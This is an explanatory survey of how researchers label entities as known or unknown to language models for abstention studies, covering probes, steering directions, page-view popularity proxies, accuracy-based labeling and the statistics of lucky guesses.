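# Labeling entities as known or unknown to a language model for abstention research

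## What a known-or-unknown label is for

Language models often answer questions about people, films or towns they have no information about, and their invented answers read as smoothly as true ones. Much research therefore tries to make models abstain, or decline to answer because they lack the knowledge. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) count a reply as abstention if the model expresses uncertainty, says it can't answer, declines, or objects that the entity or premise is not real. They distinguish this from refusing a harmful request.

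Abstention research needs a list of entities (the named things that questions are about), sorted into those the model knows and those it does not. Researchers have to infer which entities a model knows from indirect tests, and these tests disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### One question, three athletes

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models of the Bielik family, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." The names came from three groups of 42: famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski; real but obscure athletes, such as lower-league players; and invented names like "Roman Lewandowicz".

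Saying that a Bielik model knows Lewandowski could mean that his name appeared many times in its training text, or that the model answers questions about him correctly, which is a much higher bar. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and had another language model grade them. When all five had to be correct, the smallest Bielik model (1.5 billion parameters) succeeded with none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest (11 billion) with 19. A more lenient grading, which forgave omissions and cut-off sentences, raised those counts to 6 and 33. The small models mostly identified the person correctly but added false achievements.

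The claim could also be about the model's internal activity. In all four models, this activity distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. That was true even of the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, which did not reliably produce true sentences about the famous people.

Finally, someone might use "known" to mean only that the entity exists, which is a fact about the world, not the model. The lower-league player exists and Roman Lewandowicz does not, yet a model may have learned equally little about both. A model can also learn about entities that don't exist. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats entities from well-known fiction as familiar, since they probably appear in a model's training data, and contrasts them with newly invented entities, which should not appear in any model's training data.

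| Sense of "known" | Robert Lewandowski | An obscure lower-league player | "Roman Lewandowicz" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is common in training text | Yes | Rare or absent | No |
| The model answers correctly | Depends on the model | Almost certainly not | There is no one to describe |
| The activations register the name | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
| The entity exists | Yes | Yes | No |

### Activations, steering and probes

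A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token and every layer, the model computes lists of numbers called activations. The most important of these lists is the residual stream, which runs through the whole stack. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in the residual stream at each token. Such a list is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so it can be moved in a direction.

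Steering does exactly that while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With a direction that points from "known" toward "unknown", a positive strength should produce more abstentions and a negative strength fewer. The commonest recipe for the direction is a difference of means:

direction = average activation on questions about unknown entities − average activation on questions about known entities

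Itai and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many learned features, each with its own direction.

Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the papers scale them differently. Ferrando and colleagues used values between 400 and 550, which made the push about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Google's Gemma-4-12B with strengths of up to 24, but multiplied each by the typical size of a single entry in the activation. The activation has 3,840 entries, so a strength of 24 gives a push about 0.39 times the vector's length. Ferrando and colleagues' strengths are therefore about twenty times larger, but their pushes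 are only about five times larger relative to the vector's length.

A probe reads the model's activations without changing them. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the entity is unknown. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka probed the activation at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The last token of the entity's name gives a slightly stronger signal, but an odd spelling can affect the activations there regardless of whether the model knows the entity.

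AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly drawn unknown entity higher than a randomly drawn known one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. Brzezinka's probes reached 0.99 or better on 42 famous and 42 invented athletes, so they put at most about 18 of the 1,764 possible pairs in the wrong order. The same kind of probe reached only 0.82 to 0.91 when separating obscure real athletes from invented ones. Researchers usually try every layer and report the best, which raises the AUROC expected by chance above 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random and repeated that search, one shuffle in twenty still gave an AUROC above roughly 0.72 to 0.74.

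### Where the label enters an experiment

A steering experiment first uses the label to build the direction. Itai and colleagues computed theirs from 64 pairs of questions that shared a template and differed only in the entity, like "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about a made-up novel called *Starlight Reverie*. They matched the questions because a difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets, whether or not it has to do with knowledge. When they built directions from question sets of unrelated origin, steering had a consistently weaker effect. Even with matched templates, the names still differ. Brzezinka contrasted famous athletes with a pool of obscure and invented ones, and acknowledges that the resulting direction may reflect popularity, whether the athlete exists or the look of the name, as well as familiarity.

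The label then helps experimenters choose the steering strength. A push that is too weak changes nothing, and one that is too strong makes the model abstain on everything or produce garbage. Ferrando and colleagues chose their strength on a validation set of labeled entities held back for the purpose. Itai and colleagues tried magnitudes from 2 to 32 in both directions and concentrated on 16, which changed abstention most while rarely ruining the text. The best strength depends on which abstentions the experimenter wants, and the label determines that. Picking whatever strength yields the most abstentions can also mislead. Che and Li took the feature that Ferrando and colleagues had found for unknown entities and set it to values it reaches on ordinary questions. Abstention hardly changed until they pushed the feature past that range, so a strong steering effect is poor evidence that the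 model uses the feature to decide when to abstain.

The last use of the label is scoring. Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about entities labeled unknown and counted refusals, which steering brought close to 100 percent. That count excludes entities the model knows, and the same intervention also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Brzezinka tested known entities by varying the steering strength on Gemma-4-12B. At the strongest push toward "unfamiliar", the model refused to identify any of the 42 famous athletes. This is an impressive demonstration that the direction affects refusal, but such strong steering would be worthless as a remedy for invented answers because the model also refuses questions about entities it knows.

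Most experiments use one set of labels for all three purposes. A mistake in the labels then affects both the direction and the score, so the score may not reveal it.

### Counting abstentions

In a hypothetical test with one question about each of 100 entities labeled unknown and 100 labeled known, the steered model abstains on 80 questions about the first group and 10 about the second.

| | Model abstains | Model answers |
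|---|---|---|
| Labeled unknown | A = 80 | B = 20 |
| Labeled known | C = 10 | D = 90 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- abstention rate = A / (A + B) = 80/100 = 0.80
- collateral refusal rate = C / (C + D) = 10/100 = 0.10
- steering precision = A / (A + C) = 80/90 = 0.89

At a higher strength, the model might abstain on 95 unknown entities and 45 known ones. The abstention rate would rise to 0.95, but the collateral refusal rate would also rise, to 0.45, and precision would fall to 95/140, or 0.68. Reporting only the abstention rate would make this change look like an improvement.

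Precision has a property that the two rates lack: it depends on how many entities of each class the experimenter put in the test. Keep the first steered model, with rates of 0.80 and 0.10, and test it on 100 unknown and 900 known entities. It abstains on 80 of the unknown and 90 of the known, and precision falls from 0.89 to 0.47 although the model has not changed at all. In general, with r known entities for every unknown one,

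steering precision = abstention rate / (abstention rate + r × collateral refusal rate)

The same arithmetic holds for any classifier. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* simulates a classifier whose precision is 0.87 at one class ratio and 0.39 at a more imbalanced one, with identical error rates. For the same reason, a model that abstains at random has a precision equal to the share of unknown entities in the test. That share is 0.50 in the 100-and-100 example and 0.67 in Brzezinka's steering study, which uses 42 famous athletes and 84 unfamiliar ones.

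Those athletes also provide a real example. Before any steering, Gemma-4-12B refused on 24 percent of the famous athletes, 81 percent of the obscure real ones and 64 percent of the invented ones. Each group had 42 names, so these are 10, 34 and 27 refusals. The same answers give a precision of 61/71, or 0.86, if both unfamiliar groups count as unknown, and 27/37, or 0.73, if only the invented names do and the obscure athletes are left out. A precision figure is hard to interpret without the class sizes, and the refusal rates on known and unknown entities are safer for comparing studies.

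The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. Itai and colleagues call the collateral refusal rate the over-abstention rate, and *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, calls it an over-conservativeness score. The survey calls the abstention rate abstention recall. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test collection of unanswerable questions, reports recall and precision, and its results are a good reason to report both. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets, so unsteered models rarely declined questions they should have answered, but one of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, had an average recall of only 0.46.

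Using the same name for different formulas is more likely to mislead readers. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) defines the abstention rate as all abstentions divided by all questions, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). In the 100-and-100 example, this gives 0.45, while the definition above gives 0.80. The paper also defines precision differently, as the share of the model's answers that are correct rather than the share of its abstentions that are justified.

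### Knowing an entity and knowing a fact

The table lists labels for entities, but people ask about facts. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, defines knowledge at the level of facts. Each piece of knowledge corresponds to a set of questions that ask for it in different words. If the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold under every wording tested, the fact counts as known regardless of the prompt. If some wordings succeed and others fail, the model has stored the fact but does not always produce it. If no possible wording succeeds, the fact is unknown to that model. A test can establish which facts a model produces, but it can only estimate which facts the model has stored, because nobody can try every wording.

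An entity label compresses many such facts into one word, using a rule that someone has to choose. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, label an entity known if the model gets two of its attributes right. A model can meet that standard for a footballer by giving his birthplace and club, yet not know who refereed his first professional match. If it then abstains on the question about the referee, this counts as a collateral refusal in cell C, even though abstaining was right. Errors also occur in the other row, because a model may know an entity but miss the tested attributes, which gets the entity labeled unknown. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own labels, as well as the opposite one, that lucky guesses get an entity labeled known when the model knows nothing about it.

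The more serious problem is in cell D, which collects every answer about a known entity, true or false. Unless the answers themselves are checked, an invented world title for Robert Lewandowski lands in the same cell as a true answer about him. *Know Your Limits*, by contrast, gives correct and incorrect answers separate columns. False answers are likely when a model recognizes an entity but has no facts about it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that makes it decline to answer by default, and a "known entity" feature that switches this circuit off. The feature can still fire when the model recognizes a name but has nothing else stored about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible reply. Brzezinka looked for a signal that separated the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it embellished. The results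 were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds. The best probe reached 0.93, but this was on the largest model and with only 42 athletes.

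## Outside counts: page views, links and mentions in training text

Researchers can label an entity as known or unknown without running the model, by looking up how much attention the entity gets. For example, an athlete whose Wikipedia article gets a million views a month is labeled known, and one whose article gets twenty is labeled unknown. This method assumes that names people look up often are also common in training text, and that a model learns more about names that are common there. Both assumptions hold on average, but much less reliably for any particular entity.

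Page views are free to download and take little computing to process. Every model gets the same labels, which helps when comparing models. The labels are also available when a developer keeps its training text secret.

### PopQA and the long tail

Later work follows two papers from late 2022. One of them, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, a free database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a question, such as who directed a given film. Earlier question sets mostly covered famous subjects. PopQA also covers the long tail of entities that people rarely write about, and it lists each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.

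OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35 percent of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it answered 19 percent correctly, only slightly more than the 15 percent for GPT-Neo 6B, a far smaller model. The advantage of larger models was almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for one of the smallest models to about 0.4 for GPT-3.

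Even a correlation of 0.4 is weak. Suppose a model answers 35 percent of questions correctly and an experimenter splits the subjects into a popular and an unpopular half. At a correlation of 0.4, the model answers about 54 percent of questions correctly in the popular half and 16 percent in the unpopular half. If the experimenter labels the popular half "known", the model still gets nearly half of the questions about those "known" subjects wrong.

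Mallen and colleagues also tested a system that looked up a passage when the subject's page views fell below a threshold and otherwise relied on the model's memory. This raised accuracy on PopQA by up to 10 percent and halved the cost of running GPT-3, so a rough label can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual entities.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25 percent on questions with around ten such documents to above 55 percent on those with around ten thousand. Human annotators, who had the relevant text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that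 those questions were not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents cause the knowledge. They chose questions at every level of document count, deleted every document that mentioned a chosen question's subject and answer together, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest of the corpus. The model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many such documents. This is strong evidence that models learn facts from repeated exposure to the subject and answer together, but a popularity label is based on the subject alone. Counts of the subject alone also correlated with accuracy overall, though the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. Abstention research mostly concerns such rare facts.

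The models in both papers are now old, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models still fail on rare, cultural and time-dependent knowledge, although scaling has improved average performance. The level of popularity at which an entity becomes known to a model has changed, so a threshold chosen for GPT-3 can't be reused for a current model.

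### From a count to a label

A popularity label requires a count, a time period and a cutoff. Page views are the most common count. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, matched the answer options of multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia articles and collected ten years of monthly views. Options without an article scored zero, so a real village with no article would score the same as an invented one. Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Folklore*, averaged one year of views for 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia.

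Other counts measure how well an entity is documented. EntityQuestions, an older question set, uses counts of Wikipedia hyperlinks. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses the number of statements in an entity's Wikidata entry, such as its date of birth or location. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven counts, including page views, statements, references and site links. Site links normally connect a Wikidata entry to its articles in different language editions of Wikipedia, so they reflect how widely the entity is covered, but *KGHaluBench* describes them as links from other entities.

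Counting names in training text comes closest to what researchers want to know, but few developers publish that text, and searching it takes a lot of work. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion training tokens of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The indexing alone took 16 machines a week.

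| Count | Study | Period or text | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Abdallah and colleagues | 2015 to 2024 | Low, medium and high, with cuts at 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Page views | Chowdhury and colleagues | 2024 | Five groups of equal size |
| Wikidata statements | Giordano and Razniewski | Wikidata entries | Under 20, 20 to 49, 50 or more |
| Documents with subject and answer | Kandpal and colleagues | Public training corpora | 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on |
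| Mentions of a name | Mozafari and colleagues | OLMo's training text | The 200 least and 200 most mentioned of each type |

With five equal groups, the boundaries depend on which entities are in the sample, so a term could move from the bottom fifth to the middle if the researchers added more obscure ones. Abdallah and colleagues divide each score by that of the most popular option in the same question. This suits their multiple-choice tests, but the same entity can be "high" in one question and "medium" in another. Keeping only the extremes separates the two classes more clearly but leaves out the entities whose labels are most doubtful.

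The period over which page views are counted matters because people keep reading Wikipedia after a model's training text ends. Suppose an athlete's article gets 50 views a month for 119 months, then 500,000 in the month of an Olympic victory. Its ten-year average is about 4,200 views a month. If the victory came after the training text ended, a label based on that average reflects fame that the model could not have learned about. Mozafari and colleagues therefore stopped counting on December 31, 2024, the cut-off date of OLMo's training text, and mention Greenland as a subject whose popularity may rise afterwards. Robertson and colleagues counted views through 2025, although some of the models they tested, such as Llama 3.1, have a knowledge cut-off of December 2023.

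### Do page views track training text?

OLMo makes it possible to check the first assumption directly. Mozafari and colleagues sampled people, locations, organizations, art and products from Wikidata and kept the 400 entities of each type shown in the table, 2,000 in all. The rank correlation between page views and mentions in the training text averaged 0.76 across the five types.

Much of this correlation comes from choosing only the most and least mentioned entities. If page views separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation averaged 0.41 for often-mentioned entities and 0.10 for rarely mentioned ones, and it was zero for rarely mentioned people. Page views are therefore good for separating very common names from very rare ones but nearly useless for ranking the rare ones.

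The researchers also had OLMo models judge which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's judgments had a correlation of 0.80 with mentions overall and 0.31 among rare entities, so the model retains some information, not captured by page views, about how often it encountered a name. However, a model can judge that a name is popular without knowing any fact about the entity.

Most models have secret training text, which rules out this check. Abdallah and colleagues substituted the probability a model gives to the name itself:

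name familiarity = average over the name's tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens)

Across 22 open models, the rank correlation between this quantity and page views averaged 0.70. Among the Qwen2.5 models tested, it ranged from 0.51 for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.85 for the largest (32 billion), which were also the lowest and highest values overall. This suggests that page views work as a stand-in for exposure in many models, not only OLMo. But a name made of ordinary words can be probable even if the model has never encountered the entity it names, and the formula again uses no facts about that entity.

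### Does popularity track knowledge?

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after marking which entity each mention refers to, including indirect mentions like "the team". Of the predictors compared, the number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer best predicted the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA, ahead of page views and of passages that mention only one of the two. This model answered 7.4 percent of all the questions correctly, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Popularity is a crude substitute for counting these shared passages, because articles about a much-discussed person may seldom mention the fact in question.

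Giordano and Razniewski prompted three models to state all the facts they could about 600 entities, 200 from each statement-count group, instead of testing facts chosen in advance. One of the three, Llama 4 Scout, also compared all the replies, including its own, with Wikipedia and web text. The results below give the share of a model's stated facts that the texts supported and the share of facts in the texts that the model stated.

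| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Stated facts supported | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reference facts produced | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Stated facts supported | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reference facts produced | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Stated facts supported | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reference facts produced | 9% | 9% | 9% |

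Only DeepSeek V3.2's results fit the idea that models know popular entities better. GPT-5.4 produced more facts about the most documented entities, but a slightly smaller share of its claims was supported. For Llama 4 Scout, the statement count made almost no difference.

Llama's flat results don't prove that it has learned equally little about all three groups. In a separate experiment, a different prompt raised the share of reference facts it produced from 6 to 13 percent, so the model had evidently left out facts it could produce. The entities also covered a narrow range of popularity, because each had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters, which excludes most very obscure entities. A wider range might well show a stronger effect of popularity.

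### Entities that get the wrong label

The most obvious problem is that models can lack facts about popular entities. Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models for an overview of an entity, including three particular facts. They checked whether each answer described the right entity. Among the large commercial models' answers that passed, about 40 percent had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. A popularity label would not identify that fact. Adding more counts did not solve this. The team estimated each question's difficulty from seven counts, the type of entity and the facts requested, but the estimates had a correlation of only −0.40 with the models' scores. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which gave a point for abstaining.

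The opposite error occurs when a model knows an entity that few people look up. Gottesman and colleagues followed individual facts through training and found that their model newly learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared in only one to ten passages and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than a thousand times. When a fact appears during training probably matters, and so does how the text refers to the entity, since the model did better on facts whose passages named both entities explicitly.

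Some correct answers about obscure entities are guesses. Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy on questions asking which country an entity is in, regardless of the entity's popularity, most likely because a name often hints at the country. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity on questions asking who directed a film, where the answer is harder to guess. A popularity label can therefore look accurate or useless depending on which facts the experimenter asks about.

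Ambiguous names distort the counts. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, its football team or an animal, and a plain text search counts them all together. Searching for aliases too can make this worse. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for every known alias and ignored capitalization, only 27 percent of the retrieved passages were about the right entity. The share was 84 percent with only the full name and correct capitals, and above 97 percent with their own annotations. Mozafari and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. Ambiguity can also affect the model's answer when an obscure person shares a name with a celebrity, so Robertson and colleagues added years of birth and death to questions about people.

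Page views can also mislead when the article and most of the training text are in different languages. Views of a Bengali article measure the interest of Bengali readers, which may have little to do with how much a mostly English corpus contains about the subject. Accuracy still rose with page views in all six models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, so the label is somewhat informative there. But the models generally did worse on cultural subjects than on others. GPT-4o answered 24 percent of the entertainment questions correctly and 48 percent of the health questions. The two categories may also differ in popularity, so these figures alone don't show that the language of the training data caused the gap. Wikidata also covers non-English entities less thoroughly, so a low statement count may reflect who edits the database more than how well known the entity is.

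### The case for a label that ignores the model

Despite these errors, Abdallah and colleagues defend page views because they are external and the same for all models. Page views do not change with the format of the question or with a model's tendency to guess or decline, whereas a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. In their tests, five models first answered questions freely and then chose among four options, with the three wrong options all more popular than the right one. On questions the models had answered correctly without options, they picked the right option only 52 percent of the time. Labels based on those choices would have marked as unknown many facts that the models could recall.

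Labels set beforehand from page views are particularly useful in steering experiments because they stay fixed when the intervention changes the model's behavior. Using one list for several models is also reasonable as far as exposure goes. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

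Even so, the models learn different amounts from similar text. When Robertson and colleagues drew questions from the same pool of entities, 55 percent of small models' attempted answers didn't match the entity's description, compared with 12 percent for large commercial models. A shared list can't reflect this difference. The researchers tuned the weights of their seven counts to predict how well models answer, using results from 34 models, but this makes the popularity score depend on model behavior.

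## The model's own answers: labeling by accuracy

An accuracy label marks an entity as known to a model if the model answers questions about it correctly. The label applies only to that model, so researchers have to relabel the entities for each model they study. They also need an answer key, which usually limits them to facts listed in a database such as Wikidata.

### Two right answers per entity

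Ferrando and colleagues drew basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, between 7,487 and 10,895 of each type, with three to six attributes per entity. For a player, the attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams. They gave Gemma 2 the entity's type and name and the name of an attribute, and had it fill in the value. They used the base versions of the model (2 and 9 billion parameters), which are trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants.

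A fuzzy string matcher, which tolerates small differences in spelling, compared each value with Wikidata. An entity counted as known if at least two values were right and as unknown if all were wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right value.

They accept some errors from lucky guesses and failed recall because they wanted only a reasonable separation between known and unknown entities. That is enough to find features that differ on average between the two groups, but less adequate for scoring abstentions.

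### Asking the same question many times

A model's answer can change with the examples in the prompt and, if it picks tokens at random, from one attempt to the next. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) accounted for both with a method called SliCK in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To test whether teaching a model new facts makes it hallucinate, they first had to identify which facts were new to it.

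SliCK labels individual questions instead of entities. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question in ten different prompts, each starting with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, generated by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The fraction of correct answers among the 10 greedy and 160 sampled ones estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly, and determines the question's category. The shares below are out of 81,700 training questions.

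| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 34% | Where is Benedict located? |

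The Unknown labels were mostly accurate. In all of Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the model answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly. This figure rose when they used fewer than ten prompts to make the labels, so with fewer prompts they had labeled some facts Unknown that the model could produce.

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *BARREL*, used the same boundary to train reasoning models to admit ignorance. They sampled answers repeatedly with several prompts and labeled a question known if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model to give the right answer to known questions and to reply "Sorry, I don't know" to the others. The model therefore learned to answer with confidence even questions that it had answered correctly only once.

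Gekhman and colleagues also trained a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on a set that was half Unknown questions, with the answers to those replaced by "I don't know". The resulting model answered 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right, compared with 43 percent for a model that answered everything. But it answered only 36 percent of all the questions correctly, about seven fewer per hundred than the model that answered everything.

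### How often luck passes the test

Suppose a model knows nothing about an entity and guesses each of n attributes correctly with probability g, independently of the others. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule,

chance of the label "known" = 1 − (1 − g)^n − n × g × (1 − g)^(n − 1)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that the model guesses no values correctly and that it guesses exactly one correctly. With four attributes and a 0.2 chance of guessing each value correctly, both terms are 0.41, which leaves 0.18. So 18 percent of the entities the model knows nothing about are labeled known. For another 41 percent, the model guesses one value correctly and the entity is dropped from the data. As a result, 31 percent of the remaining entities that the model knows nothing about are mislabeled.

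The number of attributes and the odds differ by type. The table's last column shows the opposite error for an entity whose attributes the model recalls correctly half the time.

| Type | Attributes | Unknown entity labeled known | Unknown entity discarded | Half-known entity labeled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 3 | 10% | 38% | 13% |
| City or song | 4 | 18% | 41% | 6% |
| Film | 6 | 34% | 39% | 2% |

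If the model guesses equally well about films and players, an unknown film is more than three times as likely as an unknown player to be labeled known. If steering seems to work better on players than on films, part of the difference may come from the labels.

Real attributes are not equally easy to guess, as the country questions in PopQA showed. If the chances of guessing correctly for a city are 0.6 for the country, 0.05 each for population and elevation, and zero for the coordinates, only 6 percent of unknown cities pass. Correct guesses can also be correlated, which raises the figure. For example, a model that guesses a song's artist from its title will probably get the genre right too.

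The rule that one correct sample is enough is more exposed to luck. With k samples,

chance of the label "known" = 1 − (1 − g)^k

If each sample has a 5 percent chance of a hit, 16 samples will include at least one hit 56 percent of the time. With 170 samples, as in SliCK, at least one hit is practically certain, and even a 1 percent chance per sample produces one 82 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the model has the same chance of being right on every question. If it instead repeats the same guess each time it sees a question, extra samples add nothing, and an average accuracy of 5 percent means that only 5 percent of the questions pass. The actual share is probably somewhere in between and depends on what the questions ask. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 53 percent of questions about where someone was born were labeled Unknown, compared with only 5 percent of questions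 about which country something is in. Models may know more about countries, but a country is also much easier to guess by chance in 170 attempts.

A stricter rule accepts fewer lucky guesses but also misses more weak knowledge. If the rule requires four right answers out of 16, a model that guesses with a 5 percent chance of being right each time passes less than 1 percent of the time. But a fact that the model recalls on one attempt in ten passes only 7 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent under the one-hit rule. Requiring every answer to be right, as in the strict grading of the Polish athletes, misses even more of this weak knowledge. No cutoff can solve this, because a low success rate looks the same whether it comes from guessing or from poor recall.

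### What else moves the label

The prompt matters, though the evidence on wording is mixed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared questions that stayed close to the source text with natural rephrasings. None of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference, but the tests compared overall score distributions, so individual facts could still have changed category. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of example questions affected individual answers, so they used ten sets of them.

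Letting the model reason before it answers has a clearer effect, even on simple questions that require no reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that just adding a cue to think step by step significantly improved recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once. For Qwen3-32B on a set of hard factual questions, the number nearly doubled.

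Some of this gain doesn't depend on what the model writes while reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. Accuracy on questions about Wikidata facts was 55 percent, compared with 46 percent with reasoning off. An experimenter labeling facts by single answers would thus have labeled about one fact in ten differently because of the filler text. Recalling related facts while reasoning helps further, but if the model invents those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Labels made with reasoning off therefore don't apply in a steering experiment with reasoning on.

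Grading also introduces errors. SliCK requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer that is worded differently counts as wrong. Of 100 answers that failed the match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were either more specific or less specific than the reference. Yang and colleagues accept a reply that appears anywhere within one of the reference answers, so "lady" would pass for "My Fair Lady". This matcher agreed with human graders on 88 of 100 answers, as did a grader based on GPT-3.5. Fuzzy matching accepts misspellings, but depending on its cutoff, it may also accept 1984 when the answer is 1985.

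The effect of such errors depends on the labeling rule. If one right answer out of 16 samples is enough to label a fact known, a matcher that wrongly accepts 1 percent of wrong answers mislabels 15 percent of unknown facts. If every answer has to be right, the errors that matter are right answers that the matcher rejects, since one rejection is enough to label a known fact unknown.

The labels may also come from a different version of the model than the abstentions. Ferrando and colleagues labeled entities with base models but measured refusals in the chat versions, which had been trained to decline some factual questions. Further training can change what a model recalls, so the base models' labels may not hold for the chat versions. In an extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on Unknown facts alone until it had learned them all. It then answered only 56 percent of HighlyKnown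 test questions correctly, down from 96 percent earlier in the same training.

Labeling with the chat model avoids this mismatch, but researchers must then decide how to count refusals. The chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, refused almost all of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about basketball players. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, nearly every player is labeled unknown, however famous. Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out and calculate the share of the remaining answers that are right. A model that declines seven times and answers correctly once then scores 100 percent. This hardly affected their results, since fewer than 5 percent of responses were refusals or otherwise impossible to grade. But the models in abstention research decline often, so the two methods can give the same entity opposite labels.

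Discarding entities with intermediate accuracy makes the two classes easier to tell apart. Suppose a probe ranks pairs of one known and one unknown entity. It is always right when both are clear cases, right 75% of the time when one is doubtful, and right 50% of the time when both are. On clear cases alone, its AUROC is 1.0. If a fifth of each class is doubtful, the same probe's AUROC is 0.90.

Doubtful cases are common. In SliCK, 42 percent of the training questions are MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, and an experiment that kept only the extremes would exclude them all. Doubtful cases are also useful for training. Gekhman and colleagues' model answered 70 percent of MaybeKnown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples, but 60 percent after fine-tuning on HighlyKnown ones. A direction or probe built only from extremes may also do worse on the doubtful cases, where deciding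 whether to abstain is hardest.

### Facts that a model holds but rarely states

All these rules count a fact as unknown when the model fails to state it, but the model may still have stored it. Calderon and colleagues tested for storage by showing a model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. If the model usually supplied the answer, by continuing the text or in reply to a direct question, they called the fact encoded. A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions about it without this context. Two questions followed the direction of the source text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

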